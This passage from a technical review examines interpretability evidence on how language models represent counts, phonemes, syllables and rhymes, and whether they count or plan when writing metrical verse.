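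The confusion comes from judging how clean a curve is by the number of directions it takes up. Points spaced evenly around a circle have half of their variation in each of two directions, so a perfect circle would fail a test that requires 90% in one. A representation that contains little information about the count can still pass that test. In Gemma-2-2B, the average representation for bracket depth 0 points in a distinct direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. With one distant point and ten close together, a single direction covers almost all the variation, but it mainly separates text outside brackets from text inside them. This fits the weak performance of the bracket-depth probes, which were at least 99% accurate on training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on test data.

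It is also doubtful that bracket depth and table columns can be read from single tokens. An opening bracket looks the same at depth 2 and depth 7, as does the bar between table cells in every column. Unless something else in the text indicates the answer, the model has to count the earlier brackets or bars. Table columns may then be a running count with a very simple geometry, which would contradict the proposed rule. The models also differ. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a single direction accounted for nearly all the variation for indentation and table rows, but in the same layers of the Gemma models it never accounted for more than about 65% on either task.

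Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the averages, as the boundary heads do in Claude. They compared the distances between averages before and after the head's query transformation. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so 0 means the head preserves the arrangement. For bracket depth, no head scored above 0.131. For indentation, the highest scores were 0.803 in Qwen3-4B and 0.214 and 0.331 in the Gemma models.

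The Qwen heads with high scores for indentation kept the levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, while the heads with high scores for magnitude had correlations of at most 0.23. But there were only six indentation levels, and the measure treats forward and reverse order the same, so about one random ordering in ten would score at least 0.77. The result for any single head is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism like Claude's.

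In a final patching experiment, they replaced a token's position along the three main directions for each quantity with that of a token with a different value. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the probe's accuracy on indentation from 94.7% to 28.2%, while replacing three random directions made almost no difference. The Bassi and Tomar workshop abstract says that the patching "causally confirms" that these directions carry information relevant to the task. The full paper claims only that the information is concentrated there, which is the better reading because the experiment measured the probe's accuracy, not whether the model then wrote the wrong indentation.

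### Training a model towards a neater helix

If a model uses its curve to count, making the curve neater might improve its counting. Todd and colleagues tested this by training two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on text wrapped at widths of 20 to 150 characters. In both, they left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to the first six layers. One version learned to predict the next token as usual. The other received no feedback on its predictions and learned only to move its layer-5 vectors towards an ideal helix. The point for count *c* on this helix is

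*u<sub>c</sub>* = (cos(2π*c*/*T*), sin(2π*c*/*T*), *c*/*T*)

with *T* = 155. Three linear probes, two for the circular coordinates and one for the count, read the model's position in this three-dimensional space. For each count, let *m<sub>c</sub>* be the average position of the tokens with that count and *t<sub>c</sub>* the target, which is *u<sub>c</sub>* after rotation and scaling to fit the model's original curve. For *N* different counts, training minimises

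(1/*N*) Σ<sub>c</sub> ‖*m<sub>c</sub>* − *t<sub>c</sub>*‖² / *r*² + (*σ*/*σ*<sub>0</sub> − 0.5)²

The first term pulls the averages onto the helix, with *r*² as a fixed scale. The second term pushes *σ*, the scatter of individual tokens around their average, toward half of *σ*<sub>0</sub>, its original value. The next table shows the results, including scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

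| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Fit to helix (R²) | Average line-break error (characters) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Trained on next tokens | 0.73 | 4.6 | 64.9% | 52.5% |
| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 | 62.5% | 49.8% |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error without any feedback on line breaks, so representing the count better seems to help. Training on next tokens reduced the error further while hardly changing the fit to the helix, so the version with the neatest helix was not the best at breaking lines. Next-token training also did less harm to the model's general abilities.

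The error also depends on more than counting. It averages over widths up to 300 characters and different numbers of earlier lines. With only one to three earlier lines, the original model's average error was 32.9 characters, and it sometimes broke lines 40 to 100 characters too early. It may have been unsure of the width rather than wrong about the count. The measure can't record late breaks, because the text it uses never runs past the limit. A model could therefore improve its score partly by becoming more reluctant to break lines. With five or more earlier lines, the errors of the two trained versions differed by only about 0.4 characters.

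Todd and colleagues also tried simpler training targets. Training one probe to give the correct count, with no curve, reduced the error to 7.9 characters, which is 5.6 of the 6.2 characters by which the helix reduced it. Placing the counts evenly along a straight line gave an error of 8.4, and using only the circle gave 8.2. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making the count more accurate, and the helical shape adds little.

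They ran the causal test that T-Tech's study lacked, an ablation at layer 5. They removed the three PCA directions along which the average vectors for different counts vary most. At a width of 150, the original model's error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. Llama therefore relies on information in those directions to break lines.

Removing the three probe directions used for the helix training, by contrast, did little harm at widths up to 150, although the error grew on longer lines. Training an ideal helix in these directions worked, but training one in the PCA directions left the error almost unchanged, at 13.2 characters. Neater geometry therefore did not help much in the directions that the model depends on most.

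Patching gives a similar result. Copying the helix alone into the original model barely helped, whichever trained version it came from. The team then ranked the 4,096 directions at layer 5 by how much the original and helix-trained models differed along them. Copying the top 64 didn't help, but copying the top 1,024 reduced the error to 9.3. In layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions reduced the error to about the same level. The useful changes therefore involve many directions besides the helix at layer 5, and fewer directions in later layers.

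The early layers may have to count more accurately to produce a neater helix, and this may also improve information about the line elsewhere in the same vectors. The neater helix would then be more a sign of better counting than its cause. The results on longer lines are consistent with this explanation. Over counts up to 300, the helix-trained model's fit was only 0.34, but its error was lower than the original model's in 95% of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines.

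## Syllables in a word: what probes find and how tokenisation interferes

Syllables are harder to infer than letters because they depend on sound, and English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. The ending "-ed" adds a syllable in "wanted" but not in "walked", and the final "e" is silent in "time" but not in "recipe". A text-only model has to learn such differences from evidence other than spelling.

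### Evidence of sound in text

People write "an hour" but "a university" because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this distinction in the token embeddings of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on about 9,000 to 10,000 tokens whose first letter and first sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions like "hour", where a first-letter rule always fails. The classifier got all 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma.

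The models also use this information. Kim and Lee invented 500 embeddings that resemble those of real words and varied only their position along the classifier's direction. They put each one into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate, because the Chinese doesn't indicate whether to use "a" or "an". As the position moved from the typical value for consonants to the typical value for vowels, the models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". Similar experiments worked in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French. But when Kim and Lee asked the English models directly whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound, changing the position had only a weak and inconsistent effect on their answers.

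Kim and Lee call the direction phonological, meaning that it represents sound, but they labelled words by whether "a" or "an" comes before them in Wikipedia, not by their recorded pronunciation. The direction may therefore represent only which article a word takes, much as a model of French has to learn which nouns are feminine. The weak effect on direct questions fits this reading. If so, a model could choose "an" correctly without any representation of sound that would help it count syllables.

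Ordinary prose contains fewer clues to a word's syllable count. One is the comparative form, since one-syllable adjectives usually take "-er", as in "taller", and those with three or more syllables usually take "more", as in "more beautiful". Verse and pronunciation guides provide more evidence, but only for some words.

A model may pronounce common words correctly only because it has memorised their dictionary entries. To avoid this problem, Yao (2026), in *Investigating LLM's Knowledge about English G2P Rules and Pronunciation with Pseudo-words*, compared how language models and people pronounce made-up words. When all the human participants agreed on a pronunciation, the models' predictions matched it 80% of the time. Many of the mismatches suggest that the models oversimplify by using the most common sound for a spelling. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than the much weaker Llama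 3, and SpeechT5, a far smaller text-to-speech model, was more human-like than all the language models on several measures. So language models learn general but rather crude rules of pronunciation from text, and making the models larger may not help much.

### Phonemes in Llama's embeddings

A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another, such as the vowel in "cat". McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe on token embeddings to predict which of 44 English phonemes a word contains. On Llama 3.2 1B, the probe predicted the correct phonemes for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for random embeddings.

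The 42% for random vectors is suspiciously high. A random vector contains no information about a new word, so a probe should almost never get all of the word's phonemes right. Either the score gives credit for partly correct answers, or the test included training words, many of which the probe had memorised. The paper doesn't mention a separate test set, so the 96% may overstate how well the probe works on new words. Some of the 96% could also come from spelling, because embeddings contain information about letters and letters predict many phonemes.

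An intervention on the embeddings gives stronger evidence. The probe has one direction for each phoneme. McLaughlin and colleagues asked Llama for words that rhyme with a given word and changed that word's embedding *e* to

*e*′ = *e* + *c*(*μ* − *ξ*)

where *ξ* is the direction for the word's own vowel, *μ* is the direction for a different vowel and *c* sets the strength. For "leet", raising *c* changed Llama's suggestions from words with the vowel of "feet" to words with the vowel of "bed". The probe's directions therefore affect the rhymes that Llama produces. They may still contain some spelling, since turning "leet" into "let" changes the letters as well as the sound. The directions also aren't fully independent. When the team began to replace the vowel in "store" with that of "bed", words with the vowel of "feet" appeared first.

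### The attention head that carries the sound

To find the components that use this information, McLaughlin and colleagues patched activations between prompts that asked for rhymes with different words, such as "clean" and "track". One attention head in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48, where 1 means that patching fully restores the original answer, and the next-highest effect was 0.19. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme. The logit lens shows that its output favours tokens with similar sounds, including some in other scripts, such as an Arabic token pronounced "sh" for "plush" and a Hindi one pronounced "een" for "clean". McLaughlin and colleagues call it a "phoneme mover head". The tokens in other scripts make it unlikely that the head copies only English letters, although a model could also learn such matches from transliterated names.

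They checked 100 of these rhyming prompts by hand. They called the head's output coherent if at least five of its ten most favoured tokens sounded like the target rhyme. The output was coherent for 80 prompts, and for 55 of those Llama had a correct rhyme among its ten most likely next tokens. The output was incoherent for 18 prompts, and Llama had no correct rhyme for any of them. (The published figures add up to 98.)

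Two heads in layer 14 have nearly the same attention pattern. When the team removed all three heads, Llama could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. It typically wrote one letter and then the rest of the word, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", and the results didn't always rhyme. Keeping any one of the three heads preserved the ability, so removing them one at a time would not have revealed their role.

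Other models have similar representations. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a sparse feature in Gemma 2 9B that tends to activate on words that rhyme with "night", and another for words that rhyme with "deep".

### Llama's vowels and the phonetic chart

Phoneticians arrange vowels on a chart by tongue position. The horizontal axis runs from the front of the mouth to the back, and the vertical axis from close vowels, with the tongue high, to open ones, with the tongue low. The vowel in "feet", for example, is close and front. To find out whether Llama arranges its vowels in a similar way, McLaughlin and colleagues applied PCA to the layer-12 head's outputs for 5,742 words and plotted the probe's phoneme directions along the resulting components.

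The first two components roughly separated front vowels from back ones, with central vowels in between. Within each group, the second component ordered the vowels from close to open. However, the open front vowel /a/ landed near the close end of the front vowels, and /ɪ/, the vowel in "sit", was too far forward. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this is because these sounds often occur in diphthongs, which glide from one vowel to another. The third component separated voiced consonants such as "b" from voiceless ones such as "p".

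The evidence for the resemblance to the phonetic chart is modest. The analysis covers only the common English vowels, and McLaughlin and colleagues drew their own chart of Llama's vowels to fit the same data, so it isn't an independent test. Spelling could also produce part of the pattern. English spelling mostly uses "e" and "i" for front vowels and "o" and "u" for back vowels, so a model that grouped vowels by their usual letters would also separate front from back.

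### Syllable probes, layer by layer

Each English syllable normally has one vowel sound, so a model that represented all of a word's phonemes could count its syllables by counting the vowel sounds. The phoneme probe doesn't show that Llama can do this, because it detects only whether a sound is present, not how many times it occurs. "Banana" has three vowel sounds, but the first and last are the same, so a list of the phonemes present would contain only two vowels.

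Liao and Shi probed for syllable counts directly. They randomly chose 2,000 words that appear in both the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and a list of the 10,000 most frequent English words. They gave each model one word at a time, saved the last token's vector at six depths and fitted a ridge-regression probe at each depth. They trained each probe on 80% of the words. The table shows R² on the remaining 20%, averaged over ten random splits.

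| Model | Input layer | 20% depth | 40% | 60% | 80% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.020 | 0.265 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.171 |
| GPT-2 | 0.476 | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.540 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 0.505 | 0.662 | 0.631 | 0.514 | 0.464 | 0.492 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.019 | 0.470 | 0.578 | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.144 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.634 | 0.563 | 0.532 |
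| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.177 | 0.713 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.616 |
| Random vectors | −0.082 | −0.073 | 0.001 | −0.115 | −0.097 | −0.022 |

If the syllable counts have a standard deviation of about one, which is plausible for common words, an R² of 0.713 means a typical error of about half a syllable. Rounding the prediction would then give the right count for roughly two words in three. GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, does better than Mistral and not much worse than Llama 3.

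The sharp rise after the input layer may occur because, when a word has several tokens, the last token's embedding covers only the last piece, so the model has to add information about the others. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this process in Llama 2 7B to layer 1, where attention brings in information from the earlier pieces and the MLP combines it with the last one.

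The ridge penalty may also contribute. A probe needs large weights to read a count from vectors with small values, and ridge regression penalises large weights. Liao and Shi tried penalties from 10 to 2,000 and don't mention rescaling the vectors first. The low scores for Llama and Mistral at the input layer could therefore partly reflect the small values in their embeddings.

Liao and Shi also probed for the phonemes themselves. The best R² was only 0.394, again in Llama 3.1. That score is hard to interpret. They numbered the phonemes from 1 to 39 and trained a linear probe to predict the numbers, which are arbitrary labels. They also padded shorter words with zeros to eight places, so a probe could raise its score just by predicting where the word ends. They acknowledge that a different kind of probe would suit the task, but they wanted to keep theirs simple.

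Liao and Shi's rhyme test is easier to interpret. Probes had to tell 200 rhyming pairs of words from 200 non-rhyming ones, and the rhyming pairs had different final letters. On normally written words, the best accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting slashes between the letters, so that the model had to process them one by one, improved the scores of nearly every model at nearly every depth. In Llama 3.1, accuracy at 20% depth rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. But when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, the slashes didn't reliably help.

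### Measuring the mismatch between tokens and syllables

Liao and Shi suspected that syllables are harder to represent when token boundaries fall in the wrong places. To measure this, they introduced the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance, or STAD. A word of *n* + 1 letters has *n* points where a split could fall. Let *b<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if a token ends after letter *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the same for syllables. Then

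STAD = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*b<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*|

Their example is "musical", which has the syllables "mu", "si" and "cal". Llama 3's tokeniser splits it into "mus" and "ical".

| Split after | m | u | s | i | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The boundaries disagree at three of the six points, so STAD is 0.5.

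For each model, Liao and Shi then fitted separate syllable probes to 1,000 aligned words (STAD of 0) and 1,000 misaligned words (STAD above 0.25). The last column of this table repeats the scores for the general sample of 2,000 words.

| Model | Input layer, aligned | Input layer, misaligned | 40% depth, aligned | 40% depth, misaligned | 40% depth, general sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.404 | 0.009 | 0.068 | 0.023 |
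| GPT-2 | 0.027 | 0.589 | 0.980 | 0.732 | 0.629 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 0.945 | 0.555 | 0.967 | 0.758 | 0.631 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.913 | 0.804 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.188 | 0.211 | 0.939 | 0.789 | 0.703 |

At 40% depth, every model except BERT scores clearly higher on aligned words. Liao and Shi conclude that tokenisation substantially influences how well models capture syllable structure, although they describe most of their analyses as correlational.

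They suggest that misalignment is common in words with relatives in many languages, such as "musical", which is "muzikál" in Czech and "musikal" in Swedish. Misaligned words did have more such relatives in a database of cognates. But a one-syllable word with a single token always has a STAD of 0. The aligned group may therefore contain many short everyday words, and the difference could come from word length as much as from borrowing.

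### Syllables or tokens?

Token count confounds the comparison between aligned and misaligned words. If a word's STAD is 0, its token and syllable boundaries coincide, so it has as many tokens as syllables. A program that only counted tokens would have an R² of 1 on the aligned words and do worse on the misaligned words, where the two counts often differ. A probe that detects the number of tokens would therefore produce the same kind of gap that Liao and Shi attribute to better knowledge of syllables. Their control with random vectors can't rule out this explanation or word length.

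This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result, but some of Liao and Shi's scores support it. BERT's input layer has an R² of 0.999 for syllables on aligned words and 0.004 for phonemes. BERT's tokeniser normally adds a closing marker after the text. If Liao and Shi left it in, the last vector at the input layer combines the marker's embedding, which is always the same, with its position, which depends only on the number of tokens. The probe would then have had only the token count to use. It scored 0.404 on misaligned words, so the token count alone would produce a much larger gap between aligned and misaligned words than the one in Llama.

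GPT-neo also adds position information to its embeddings, and its input layer scored 0.945 on aligned words. GPT-2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it scored only 0.027 despite having the same tokeniser as GPT-neo and adding position information in the same way.

The Llama results fit either explanation. Llama's embeddings contain no position information, and aligned words have no advantage at the input layer. By 20% depth, the scores are 0.936 for aligned words and 0.783 for misaligned ones. Attention could by then have supplied the number of tokens or assembled the word. The score on misaligned words is well above BERT's 0.404, so Llama's vectors probably contain more than a token count. The extra information could be about sound or just the number of letters.

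It's also odd that both groups of words scored higher than the general sample, even though their probes had half as many training words. If misalignment were the main obstacle, a sample with all kinds of words should score between the two groups. A likely reason is that R² depends on how much the syllable counts vary. A typical error of half a syllable gives an R² of 0.75 when the variance is 1 and 0.875 when it is 2. Liao and Shi don't report the variance in each group, so part of the gap between aligned and misaligned words could also come from a difference in variance.

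Tokenisation may still make syllables harder to represent. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the last token of a multi-token word can usually be decoded as the whole word after three to five layers, but that this never happens for 23% of such words. If a model doesn't recognise a word, it can't retrieve a memorised syllable count for it. This would be a problem for split words in general, though, not only those split in the wrong place.

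### An experiment that could decide

Adding the token count as a baseline would help for the misaligned words. It can't separate the effects of tokens and syllables for the aligned ones, where the two counts are always equal. To do that, an experiment has to change the tokens and keep the word the same.

This is possible because, as Zheng and colleagues note, a vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes a method for sampling from all the possible splits with equal probability. For "musical", the options include these, provided the vocabulary contains the pieces:

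| Split | Tokens | Syllables | STAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| musical | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| mus-ical | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| mu-si-cal | 3 | 3 | 0.00 |
| mus-ic-al | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| m-u-s-i-c-a-l | 7 | 3 | 0.67 |

The most useful comparison is between "mu-si-cal" and "mus-ic-al", which have the same number of tokens. If aligning tokens with syllables helps the model, a syllable probe should be more accurate on "mu-si-cal". If the probe detects the token count, it should predict about three for both and a higher number for the word split into single letters.

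The experiment would need hundreds of words, and its probes would need to be trained on a mixture of splits in which the number of tokens doesn't predict the number of syllables. A probe trained only on the usual splits might fail on the others simply because the vectors are unfamiliar.

### Training on phonetic spellings

Liao and Shi also tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B without changing its tokeniser. They fine-tuned it on 4,200 examples that included words written in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has a symbol for each speech sound. Of these, 3,000 were general conversations, 500 were about counting syllables, 500 were about converting words to phonemes and 200 were about rhymes.

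In the conversations, each question has up to two marked words, and the answer begins with their phonetic spellings. For example, the answer to an arithmetic problem about a tree that drops leaves begins with the pronunciations of "every" and "leaves". In the syllable examples, the answer gives the word in IPA, lists its vowel sounds and uses their number as the syllable count.

The fine-tuned model did better on all three sound tasks, which used test words that were not in the training data. Its general abilities declined slightly. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 69.9% to 68.8%, and accuracy on 12 subjects from the MMLU knowledge test fell from 65.3% to 64.4%. Both are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

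The fine-tuned model learned to write out the pronunciation before counting, which may help in the same way as spelling out a word before counting its letters. Liao and Shi didn't report probes on this model, so the improvement doesn't show that its vectors came to represent syllables better. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same questions without the phonetic spellings, so some of the gain could come from practice with the tasks and the answer format.

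When asked directly about syllables, the models were again considerably more accurate on aligned words. Liao and Shi take this as further evidence that tokenisation matters, but a model that answered with the number of tokens would be right about every aligned word.

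## Syllables and rhymes in verse

To write a metrical line, a model has to keep a running total of the syllables in its words and end on a word that brings the total to the right number. Often that word also has to rhyme.

### What a metrical line demands

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Both lines have ten syllables.

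| Word | Syllables in word | Syllables so far | Syllables left of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| His | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| hunger | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| was | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| like | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| starving | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| rabbit | 2 | 10 | 0 |

A line of verse has a running count and a remaining count of syllables, as a wrapped line does of characters, but its last word has to meet more conditions. The word after "starving" must have two syllables with the stress on the first, rhyme with "grab it" and make sense. "Habit" would also fit the metre and the rhyme. "Inhabit" rhymes but is a syllable too long, and "carrot" has the right length and stress but doesn't rhyme. The prompt didn't ask for ten syllables, so the matching lengths don't prove that Claude counted.

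In many traditions, the length of a line can differ from the total number of syllables in its words. In Spanish verse, as *PoeLM* (2022) explains, two syllables can merge when one word ends in a vowel and the next begins with one. Calegario and Valença, in *Who Can Scan a Verse?*, give a Portuguese example, "Teus formosos quinze anos". Its words have eight syllables, but the end of "quinze" merges with the start of "anos", which leaves seven. A model can't memorise such mergers word by word, because they depend on the neighbouring words. Portuguese metre also counts only as far as the last stressed syllable, so the line has a length of six. Sanskrit and Ottoman Turkish metres specify which syllables must be heavy or light as well.

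### Counting syllables in sentences

*PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) tested six models on counting the syllables in 1,000 English sentences from romance novels and Reddit stories. Claude 3 Sonnet was right 55.3% of the time, GPT-4 23.3% and GPT-3.5 19.6%. The three open models scored about 7%, below the 12.1% achieved by counting vowel letters. A human annotator scored 90%. The paper's abstract gives the gap between humans and models as 45%, but the annotator's lead over Claude 3 Sonnet was about 35 percentage points.

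GPT-4 was almost as good as Claude 3 Sonnet at writing out the pronunciation of single words, so its much lower score on sentences probably comes from mistakes in adding up the syllables, not from poor knowledge of how words sound. All six models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Writing to a syllable count

*Chandomitra* (Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could translate English prose into Sanskrit verse in the Anuṣṭubh metre. A verse has four quarters of eight syllables each. In every quarter, the fifth syllable must be light and the sixth heavy, and a further rule applies to the seventh. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote the required 32 syllables 52.8% of the time and met all the rules 31.2% of the time, so about four in ten of the verses with the right number of syllables still broke the pattern.

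A translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters met all the rules 99.86% of the time with the help of a method called constrained decoding. At each step, a program takes the model's 25 most likely tokens and works out which syllable weights each would add to the verse. It discards any token that would break the metre, and if none remains, it looks further down the list. The program does the counting, so the result is not evidence that the model can count. The method can also force the model to use a metrical word that doesn't suit the sentence, and human judges gave these verses lower ratings for their broken grammar.

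*HaikuS2S* (2026), a system that answers users in spoken English haiku, also leaves the counting to a program. The program counts the vowel sounds in each line and makes the language model try again until the three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables.

In Japanese, current models seem to need less help. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) had six models write haiku with a season word and lines of 5, 7 and 5 morae, the timing units of Japanese verse. GPT-5 met both requirements in 91.7% of its poems, and Gemini 2.5 in all of its poems. But LLM-JP, a model with only 1.8 billion parameters, also met them every time, so the test may not have been very demanding. The prompts included six example haiku, and the models wrote one line at a time, which Oddi and colleagues say allowed strict enforcement of the pattern. The samples were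 also small, and 91.7% could mean 22 of 24 poems.

Morae are also easier to count in written Japanese than syllables are in written English. Nearly every kana character represents one mora, although kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese, can represent several. A model's success at Japanese haiku therefore depends partly on how well it counts characters.

### Scansion tests in 2026

Scansion means dividing an existing line into metrical syllables and marking their stress or weight. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Calegario and Valença tested 24 models on 500 Portuguese verses. The best model without special training, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the reference answer exactly on 25.8% of them. That score understates its ability to identify syllables, because an exact match also requires every stress mark and formatting detail to be right. On the syllables alone, its F1 score was 86.8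 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's syllables that are correct with the share of the correct syllables that it finds. The model had more trouble with syllables that merge across words, and found only 67.6% of them.

Fine-tuning on 7,040 scanned verses raised GPT-4.1's rate of exact matches from 9.2% to 82.4%. Some of this gain comes from learning the notation, and some may come from learning quirks of the rule-based program that produced the reference answers. Nine reasoning models had no exact matches, but each scanned only ten verses, and many of their answers were cut off, empty or in the wrong format.

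In *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry*, Tiryaki (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Ottoman Turkish verse. Claude identified the metre of 99.9% of the poems but scanned only 63.6% of 500 test lines without a mistake. Tiryaki's purpose-built statistical model scanned 77.6% correctly. Claude may have had an advantage because it was one of three language models that produced the reference answers, although they had extra information when they did so.

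Much of the difficulty comes from spelling, because Ottoman metre depends on vowel length, which modern Turkish spelling mostly leaves out. With a scholarly spelling that marks long vowels, the purpose-built model's accuracy rose to 90.6%. Claude's errors may likewise come more from missing vowel lengths than from poor counting.

The results also show that one older rule-based scanner identified the right metre for 91.0% of the poems but scanned only 2.4% of the lines correctly. A whole poem offers many clues to its metre, so a few correct syllables per line can be enough to recognise it.

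Neither scansion test shows whether a model can count syllables while composing. The model receives a finished line and can write out its syllables one by one, so it doesn't have to keep a running count internally while choosing the next word.

### Counting or a familiar form

Glaser argues in *TrochAIc* (2025) that models may write haiku without counting syllables. Models can now write 5-7-5 haiku consistently in English, but Glaser says they can't reliably write a "Haiku+1" with lines of 6, 8 and 6 syllables. Glaser compares this to a finding that language models can handle a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is common online, but don't generalise to a shift of 14. The internet likewise contains huge numbers of 5-7-5 haiku, from which a model could learn which phrases fit. Glaser gives no results for 6-8-6 poems, however, so the claim about them is a prediction.

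Models appear to fall back on familiar forms. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), GPT-4 once responded to a request for a limerick with five four-line stanzas in a different metre and rhyme scheme. In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) found that some weaker models wrote ballads in the common ABAB rhyme scheme when the prompt specified ABCB. When Oddi and colleagues fine-tuned models on haiku, the models tended to memorise patterns from the training poems instead of learning the underlying rules.

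Glaser found a similar rigidity in GPT-4o's ten-syllable lines. Three unstressed syllables in a row appear in 41% of such lines in eighteenth-century English verse, but in only 5% of GPT-4o's. When told to write like Milton, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept dividing its lines after the fourth syllable. This division could let a model write ten-syllable lines without counting to ten, by joining a familiar four-syllable phrase to a six-syllable one.

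Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from *Paradise Lost* made the pauses more varied, but the lines still had ten syllables, so a single stock division of the line can't explain their length. Glaser suggests that the model may have learned the length purely from sequences of words, but it could also have learned to count.

These examples show that models have strong defaults, but not that they can't count. A model could count correctly and still use the wrong rhyme scheme.

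### A test that could separate them

The simplest test of whether a model counts syllables or relies on its familiarity with haiku would compare its 5-7-5 poems with its poems in less familiar patterns. The model would write each poem without first drafting or counting in writing, and a program would check the syllables against a pronouncing dictionary. A model that counts should do about as well on both kinds of pattern, while one that relies on haiku should write lines of 5 and 7 syllables even when the prompt asks for 6 and 8.

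A model could pass a test that uses Glaser's 6-8-6 pattern by combining familiar ballad lines, because English hymns and ballads often alternate lines of 8 and 6 syllables. A pattern such as 9-4-11 would be a better test, since it would be harder to assemble from stock material. Tests should report accuracy for single lines as well as whole poems. If each line independently has a 60% chance of being right, only about 22% of three-line poems will be completely right.

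A second experiment could supply the first word of a line and ask the model to complete the line so that it has nine syllables in total. In this table, the words with more syllables have fewer letters.

| Opening word | Letters | Syllables | Syllables left of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Thunder | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Radio | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Let *s* be the number of syllables in the opening word and *r* the average number that the model adds. The experimenters would fit the line

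*r* = *a* + *bs*

over many such words. If the model counts syllables, each extra syllable in the opening word should shorten the rest of the line by one, so *b* should be −1. If it adds a stock phrase of fixed length, *b* should be 0. If it estimates length from letters, it should add more after "Radio" than after "Strength", which would make *b* positive.

The opening words should all have the same number of tokens in the model's tokeniser, so that the model can't use the token count to adjust the line's length. Some should be unusual in poetry, such as "zirconium", because the model is unlikely to have memorised a line that starts with them. It would also help to ask the model separately how many syllables each word has, to distinguish errors in the stored counts from errors in adding them up.

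No published study appears to have run this test. Suvarna and colleagues mention a 2023 evaluation in which models had to complete a sentence in a given number of syllables, which comes closer to this than the haiku tests do. The Portuguese benchmark doesn't help, because about 70% of its verses are in two common ten-syllable metres and it includes no unfamiliar forms.

There also seems to be no study that probes models for a running syllable count while they compose verse. The nearest result is from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which found that Qwen3 models track when a line of poetry is about to end. The models could do this from the number of tokens or the structure of the sentence, without counting syllables. The evidence from inside models writing verse is therefore about rhyme.

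### Planning and improvising

A model can rhyme without planning. At the end of the second line, an attention head can attend to the last word of the first line and retrieve its sound, as the "phoneme mover head" in Llama 3.2 1B does. By then, however, no rhyming word may fit the sentence. A model that plans would choose a rhyme earlier and write the line to lead to it.

Hanna and Ameisen consider a model to be planning only if it meets two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that suit the later one, which they call backward planning.

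The first test of planning covered a very short distance. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that has already chosen "accountant" should continue with "an", not "a". Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Removing the sparse features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the models had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Even those smaller models therefore had the beginnings of a planning mechanism.

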